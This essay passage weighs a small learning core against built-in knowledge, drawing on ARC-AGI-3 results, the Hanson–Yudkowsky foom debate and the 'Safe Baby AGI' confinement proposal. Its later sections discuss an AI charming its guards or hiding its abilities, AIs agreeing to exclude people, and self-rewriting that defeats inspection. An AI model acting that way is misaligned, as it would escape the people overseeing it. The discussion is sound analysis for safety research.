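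Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Lenat would have expected models containing more knowledge to gain more, although the larger models also had more capacity. Absolute Zero is good evidence that a model already trained on a large body of text can teach itself something new. It doesn't show what would happen if the same procedure started from random weights. The model would probably learn nothing, since it couldn't write a valid puzzle.

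### Unfamiliar games

Training on text may still leave gaps that no child has. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, argue that language models lack the core knowledge that people build later skills on. They cite tests in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, nearly matched people at inferring someone's intentions but failed badly at judging how a scene looks from another person's position, which children can do at about three. Larger models did no better at this easier task.

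Luo and colleagues propose generating large amounts of artificial training data to teach core knowledge. They don't think designers have to build it into the code. Their claim about scale now needs to be tested against much better models, and ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, gives some evidence about these models.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. The player has to find out what the keys do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Like the earlier puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, so the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

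There are 135 games, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study with 458 participants. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it on their first encounter. The claim that people can solve all the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score measures how quickly a player learns, in actions. For each completed level it is roughly

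(actions a person needs / actions the machine needs)²,

with a small bonus for beating the human figure and more weight on later levels. A machine that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1 percent. The testers stop a run after about five times the human number of actions, so even a slow success normally earns around 4 percent. At the March 2026 release, the best score among leading models was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models were completing almost nothing.

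Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 percent under the same conditions. A machine would score 62.7 percent if it completed every level with about 26 percent more actions than the human standard.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a second figure for Astra, 99.9 percent, which needs careful interpretation because the two results come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a language model each new screen and determines what it remembers. The Standard harness lets any model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit its context window.

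In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 from these two features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 with Sol's 7.8. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning turned off, so remembering its earlier work seems to have mattered more than thinking longer before each move.

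Some harnesses give a model far more specific help. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game by itself and 97.1 percent with a harness whose designers had seen some of the public games. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness. The designers had put their own understanding of certain games into the software, and that understanding should count as built in. The adapter, by contrast, is a general form of memory that any developer can use with OpenAI's models. People also remember their earlier moves, so the 99.9 percent is a reasonable measure of Astra with a memory, as long as nobody compares it with the scores of models that lacked one.

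EconoTimes was still reporting the same two figures at the end of October 2026. TNW also mentions that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 percent to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia.

It is hard to know how unfamiliar the games are to such models. *ARC-AGI-3* describes Google's Gemini 3 solving one of the older grid puzzles and using the standard ARC colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. A company could also prepare a model by generating thousands of similar games, though the private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which limits how much this would help. The games give clear feedback and do the player no lasting harm. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the organisers' warning that closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

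Still, the Atari player started with no knowledge and learned Frostbite slowly, while Astra, which had already read an enormous amount, used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 percent of the levels, presumably with the adapter. The games are different and Astra is a far larger system, so its reading can't explain the whole difference. But the difference is what Lenat's claim about knowledge and speed predicts. ARC Prize also found that Astra turned each new game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play.

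### What Sutton and Karpathy found missing

Sutton doesn't think his argument for general methods describes language models, though it may seem to. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. In his view, they have no goal outside the text, and so no measure of whether an action was right, and they don't keep learning from experience. He granted that they use massive computation, but he also saw them as a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He therefore expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as general methods had overtaken hand-built knowledge.

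The complaint about goals applies more to pretraining than to later models. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, as in Absolute Zero. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to predict the effects of its own actions, and Astra did this well. But its weights don't change while it plays. Whatever it learns stays in its notes or preserved reasoning, so Sutton's complaint about continued learning still applies.

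Karpathy gave Patel a similar list of faults a month later. He said that the models couldn't keep learning after training and relied too much on what they had memorised. But he didn't agree that a learner should begin with experience alone. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has already given it most of what it needs, and he called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a machine its starting equipment.

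If pretraining corresponds to evolution, the seed is the trained network rather than the code. Olmo's seed is 14 gigabytes long, and training it took around 2.5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight and token. This seed is rich and took a lot of computation to find, yet a short program found it. The same facts therefore fit all three views, depending on which stage one treats as the start of learning.

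Karpathy also thinks that a model could do without much of its knowledge. He distinguishes what a model learns about the world from the general skills it picks up, such as learning from its prompt, and wants to isolate these skills in a "cognitive core" that looks up facts when it needs them. He guessed that a good one might have about a billion weights. At 2 bytes each, that is 2 gigabytes, or about 6,000 times the size of nanochat's code. Bloem's and Hu's results give some reason to think that a model can learn some of these skills without facts. Nobody has yet shown that a model can lose most of its knowledge and remain as good at learning. Knowledge and the ability to learn may be hard to separate, since even looking something up requires knowing what to ask.

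### Whose predictions were better?

Language models also bear on the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a rapid jump in one machine's ability through self-improvement. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions, concludes that Hanson did somewhat better.

The reviewer agrees with Yudkowsky about Cyc, because the leading systems don't need its axioms, but sides firmly with Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a program as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. He had expected better algorithms to matter far more than better hardware, but progress after 2012 relied on enormous increases in computation. He had also expected improvements to stay within the project that made them, but most developers adopted the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech,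 images and text.

The reviewer finds it harder to decide how much human content matters. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written, and choosing the right mixture of data takes skill. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credited 18 people for the data, more than for the architecture. The reviewer adds that DeepMind's StarCraft program needed human data to get started, which is correct. The reviewer also says this of OpenAI's Dota 2 program, but that program learned by playing itself, with a good deal of hand-designed help.

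Some readers disputed the scoring. The reviewer had credited Hanson with predicting that knowledge would transfer easily between AI systems, since people reuse parts of one network in another and can sometimes merge networks by averaging their weights. One critic replied that two language models can hardly exchange knowledge except by training on each other's output. Others answered that averaging works with language models, but conceded that the networks generally need a common starting point. Another critic noted that companies mostly train each new model from scratch instead of building on the old one, which would have surprised Hanson more than Yudkowsky.

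Another objection was that Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied that each skill would need separate engineering, in which case one general program trained on text shouldn't have worked. Yudkowsky later claimed to have argued in the debate that simple architectures would generalise widely. The reviewer searched the text and couldn't find so clear a prediction, but did find Yudkowsky saying that a few deep insights would be enough. One commenter gave Yudkowsky the advantage on general architectures and Hanson the advantage on the importance of computing power and large investments, which fits the Olmo figures well. Hanson also seems to have been right that a capable mind needs a vast amount of content. He had hoped to get it from projects like Cyc, but 320 kilobytes of code turned out to be enough to collect it from text.

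## Whether a small learner can survive and keep up with better-informed rivals

Olmo's builders gave it all the text and computing time it needed, and nothing threatened it while it learned. A learner without such protection might not survive long enough to learn anything useful, or might lose to rivals that started with more knowledge. People who think a learner must start with a lot of knowledge can therefore accept that a small core could learn in principle and still expect it to fail.

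### Born able or born helpless

Young animals face the same problem. Biologists call a species precocial if its young can do a lot for themselves soon after birth. Newly hatched chickens peck for food, and newborn deer run with the herd within hours. Altricial young, such as human babies, start out helpless, yet some grow into adults with far more impressive minds than precocial animals have. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman and the biologist Jackie Chappell applied this comparison to machines in *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (2005).

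They apply the distinction to skills as well as to species, since most animals have some skills of each kind. Evolution tends to build in a skill if the animal has no good opportunity to learn it, if mistakes would kill it, or if it needs the skill too soon to learn it. Young blackcaps make their first migration alone. Some birds that hatch helpless on a cliff must still fly properly at the first attempt. Wildebeest calves must keep up with the herd soon after birth.

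Learning works better than inborn skill when the surroundings vary too much for evolution to prepare the animal. Grass is more predictable than fleeing prey, which might explain why grazing animals tend to be more capable at birth than hunting animals, which tend to be born helpless.

During childhood, the young have food, time and protection from fatal mistakes, which others must provide. The human brain alone uses about 20 percent of the body's resting energy. Parents who guard and feed their young expose themselves to predators, give up food and breed less often. Parents of precocial young avoid much of this, though they may have to provide more before birth.

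Protection can also replace built-in knowledge. A machine that faced ten choices between a safe switch and a deadly one needed ten built-in bits to be sure of surviving. If a guardian who knows the safe switches keeps the machine away from the deadly ones, the guardian needs those bits instead of the machine.

Sloman and Chappell make much the same distinction for robots. A flight controller needs its skills from the start, because mistakes while learning could be disastrous. A robot that cares for elderly people has to learn, because its tasks are too varied for anyone to program them all.

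Sloman and Chappell think that an altricial animal, one born helpless, starts with more than a simple general learning method. In a 1972 experiment, rats easily learned to connect the taste of water with sickness, and a bell with an electric shock, but they couldn't learn to connect a noise with sickness or a taste with a shock. Sloman and Chappell conjecture that the cleverest altricial animals also inherit ways of exploring. These animals play, store useful pieces of what they discover, and combine the pieces. For example, a child who can pick things up and move a hand to its mouth may join the two into one action.

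Such combinations can save an enormous amount of search. Suppose a robot has ten basic actions and faces a twelve-step task, which gives 10^12 possible sequences. If earlier play has taught it three routines of four steps each, and the task consists of these routines, it can find the solution by searching the 13^3 = 2,197 three-item sequences from its enlarged list of actions.

Sloman and Chappell say very little about how the inherited mechanisms would work, and their argument doesn't require them to be large. Their altricial robot would start with abstract knowledge of how environments can differ, then learn the details of its own. A builder could give a small core that kind of knowledge, as long as someone sheltered it.

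### Raising a young AI

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, think a sheltered childhood would also make AI safer. They argue that any practical general AI will begin in a fairly harmless, baby-like state, because it will have no experience and only the resources its builders give it. The builders can then choose its education, keep it in a confined or virtual world, reset it if necessary, and watch for signs that it is rapidly improving itself, acquiring computers or learning about warfare. They should let it develop only as far as they are comfortable with.

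Critics of confinement usually object that a superintelligent machine could charm its guards or hide its abilities. Bieger and colleagues reply that a baby AI couldn't do either, and that nobody expects a machine to go from harmless to catastrophic in one step. They would also teach it peaceful ways to reach its goals, since they think an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it doesn't have.

The dangerous moment in the plan is when a machine that can read gets access to the internet, because it could then take in a vast amount of knowledge. The plan is therefore to control when it gets that access. Developers of language models work in the opposite order. They train the network on a large part of the web before it can hold a conversation, so it has already absorbed a good deal about warfare by the time anyone can train it to behave well. The plan is therefore much better suited to a machine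 that learns from its own experience than to a pretrained one.

A learner that takes a long time to develop also needs patient support, which investors are providing to Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence. They can pay for years of learning, but they can't stop competitors from improving in the meantime.

### Why a lone learner might fall behind

Hanson's favourite example of a group that tried to pull ahead by itself is the engineer Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, then using those tools to build better ones. Six years later his team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to an amazed audience. Hanson thought that if a small group could ever improve its way past everyone else, this one should have. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools hadn't made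 it radically productive, even at improving its tools.

Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argued that too little of what Engelbart's team produced improved its ability to produce more. Both explanations fit the facts, since the team had a small community of builders and users, and its members had ordinary human brains.

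In his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected AI developers to share most of their progress. New technologies usually begin in many forms and then settle on common standards. Early cars, for instance, ran on steam as well as petrol. Once AI developers had common standards, they could exchange improvements, and the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Anyone who started from scratch would be competing against developers who had pooled their improvements.

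Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could share much of what they learn. If two systems see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. He expected developers to find it easier to let each new system learn everything again from examples.

The evidence on whether a small learner can keep up is mixed. Averaging the weights of two networks seldom works unless they had a common starting point, but engineers can also pass on knowledge as text. Readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* pointed out that hobbyists were training small open models on answers that GPT-4 had written. This avoids Yudkowsky's apple problem because the small model needs only the large one's answers, not its internal concepts, though the large model's owner can refuse access to those answers.

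Hall argued in a 2008 essay that a young machine would do better to specialise in whatever it does best and buy the rest. If it tries to improve its own hardware, software and everything else, it has to keep up with the whole world in all of them. Suppose it can do the work of a hundred engineers, while the computer industry employs a million. A machine that designs its own chips is then competing with a workforce ten thousand times its size. It could instead sell software and buy chips, getting the results of the industry's work for the price of a chip.

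This is a good reason for a small learner not to work alone, and it shows how a small learner could survive among better-informed rivals. But trade doesn't guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to pay for its electricity. The rivals may also stop trading. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, an online essay, predicts that general AIs will trade with people only until they have absorbed human technology, and then mostly with one another. Well-informed machines could stop trading with a slow machine for the same reason.

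### How a small learner could catch up

One reply from defenders of the small core is that a large enough insight can make rivals' accumulated knowledge nearly useless, as AlphaGo did to years of refinements in other Go programs. Hanson gave a fair description of the general case, in which a machine with a powerful new architecture might start with almost no knowledge but be so good at learning that after a few weeks it had more than the rest of the world put together.

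He thought this would take an implausible number of insights. Twenty in a row, each doubling the machine's effectiveness, would make it about a million times as effective, and he considered that nowhere near enough. He didn't derive the required figure, so the example mostly shows how large he thought the gap was.

A slightly better learning method is of little use to a learner that starts far behind and has to discover everything for itself. Suppose a rival starts with a thousand times as much knowledge as a newcomer, a lead of about ten doublings, and doubles its knowledge every year. If the newcomer doubles its own knowledge every month, it catches up in about eleven months. If it needs eleven months per doubling, it still learns faster than its rival but takes about 110 years to catch up.

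The other reply is that a small learner, if it can read, can take in what its rivals have published without repeating their work, so the size of their head start matters much less. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about this than they sometimes seemed to. When Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets "raw data", Hanson answered that it does, but that it also inherits a sense of which patterns to look for, and that its parents direct its attention and tell it lots of things. Yudkowsky said he imagined an AI in much the same way, with less built in at the start. Hanson still held that the AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity knows.

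Pretraining is one way to do that, and it costs far less than the original discoveries did. But it doesn't give a newcomer its rivals' secrets or the results of experiments that nobody has done. The newcomer has to trade for those, wait for them, or do the experiments itself.

It is harder to say whether progress in AI since then has come from large insights or small ones. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 because of a hundred little things. A reader replied that the main difference was far more computation, and that much of the engineering was only needed to make the larger model run. If the reader is right, a newcomer's main difficulty would be paying for computers.

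### What a small core means for takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It can be fast or slow, and happen in one project or across many. Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky estimated more than 10 percent.

*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) suggests that many such disagreements come partly from different guesses about the intelligibility of intelligence, meaning how far efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project coming after the breakthroughs. Others regard the mind as a collection of separate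 tools with no simple theory behind it.

If McCarthy is right that a small core is enough, human-level AI could arrive through a conceptual breakthrough, without much warning. The new machines would be much better than people at designing their successors, so further growth could be sudden. But people might also understand the design well enough to show that it was safe. If the mind is instead a Swiss army knife of specialized parts, Salamon and colleagues expect gradual progress and machines too complicated for anyone to prove much about.

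They lean weakly towards intelligibility. Brain size correlates with intelligence across species, among people and among rats, which suggests that more of the same machinery helps. If every gain needed a new trick, the existing machinery would be little help in producing the next one. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it may be fairly easy to evolve once an animal has a nervous system. On the other side, they note that human societies have gained a lot from particular inventions such as potato farming and Arabic numerals, as well as from general ones such as the scientific method.

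Language models fit some of these predictions from each side. Their training code is short, as expected if intelligence is easy to understand. But much of the progress came from adding hardware, over several years and in public, and nobody can read the finished weights, which is what Salamon and colleagues expected if intelligence is hard to understand. A short starting program therefore doesn't guarantee a sudden takeoff or a transparent machine.

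A small core doesn't guarantee a lasting lead either. Hanson listed designs that depend on a few crucial choices among the things that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, and a small core would be an extreme case. But he also noted that leaks let others copy the leader, and a small core is very easy to leak: nanochat's 320 kilobytes would fit in an email. If the core needs a year of training before it is powerful, its owners have to keep the secret for most of that year. On the costly-seed view, a thief could skip a search that might take honest competitors a very long time to repeat.

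The two kinds of takeoff carry different dangers. If one project gets far ahead, its machine's goals matter a great deal. Hanson took Yudkowsky to believe that a machine's values when it is weak are a poor guide to its values when it is strong. That view is a serious problem for Bieger and colleagues, who would judge the machine largely by how it behaves in childhood.

Slower, shared progress leaves more time to notice accidents and respond. Hanson wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for plausible harm from their machines, which would give insurers a reason to test the machines first. Yudkowsky objected that many AIs could stay level with one another while leaving people far behind, and then agree to exclude people. Hanson replied that the AIs would rely on property law to keep the peace among themselves, so they would not want to threaten it. This might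 protect people who own property, but only if the AIs continue to need the same institutions as people.

### AI systems that help to build AI

Whether self-improvement produces a takeoff depends on how strongly each improvement leads to others. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, compares this to a pile of uranium, in which each atom that splits releases particles that may split more atoms. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies out. Otherwise, it keeps going.

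Improvements to an AI can behave in the same way. If each one leads to k others on average, and k is below 1, a single improvement leads in the end to a total of

1 / (1 − k)

improvements, including itself. With a k of 0.5 the total is 2, and with a k of 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or above there is no limit, as long as k stays there. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can do this to its own code. It then becomes a little faster and stops, because the faster version finds nothing new to improve. Yudkowsky thought most self-improving machines would either stall like this or race ahead, since only a narrow range of feedback would produce growth that looks gradual to people.

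The AI systems that now help with AI research start from large pretrained models, so they are poor evidence that an ignorant seed could make itself capable. They are consistent with Yudkowsky's expectation in 2002 that a weak AI would contribute little to its own improvement. They also fit the results for Absolute Zero, in which larger models gained more from inventing their own puzzles.

They also fit badly with Hall's 2007 prediction that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. He expected this because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of the field. Language models turned out to be good at programming, and the code in their training text must have helped. Hall also argued that unlimited self-improvement would need a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists, which would make takeoff slower.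 A developer with one such machine can run many copies, so a community might not take long to assemble. But Hall valued a community because its members try different biases, and copies of one model mostly have the same biases.

The share of research work that machines do is a poor measure of feedback. If they did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast, and if they did half, at most twice as fast. Even ten times as much research might bring much less than ten times the progress, because experiments also need computing time and the easiest discoveries tend to come first. A company could therefore have machines write nearly all its code while k stayed well below 1.

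### Is a short program easier to inspect?

Before it has learned anything, a short program is easier to inspect. A programmer could read nanochat's 8,000 lines in a few days and check what the training rewards and whether the code contains hidden instructions.

After training, a reader can learn very little from the same lines about what the machine will do, because that depends mostly on the learned state. Olmo's 7 billion weights would take more than 200 years to read at one a second, and reading them wouldn't help much, since hardly any single weight means anything by itself. Bieger and colleagues say that nobody can predict the longer-term behaviour of an adaptive machine in a complex world, even with its blueprint and full source code.

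Some programs are hard to predict without any experience. For example, a program only a few lines long can start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, otherwise multiply it by three and add one, and then repeat these steps with the result. Nobody has proved that it always reaches 1.

A large body of starting knowledge would in some ways be easier to check if people wrote it by hand. An inspector can find Cyc's entry about noses and see whether it is right, but can't do that with a network's weights. It is very hard, though, to see what a million entries imply together.

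Inspectors need to understand how the machine works, but a short seed lets them understand only the seed. Yudkowsky hoped that researchers would understand intelligence well enough to build a machine that could prove that each change it made to itself was harmless, or at least not catastrophic. He considered this the only plausible way to make a self-improving AI safe. If a machine can rewrite itself without such proofs, the inspectors' knowledge of the original program may be out of date after the first rewrite.
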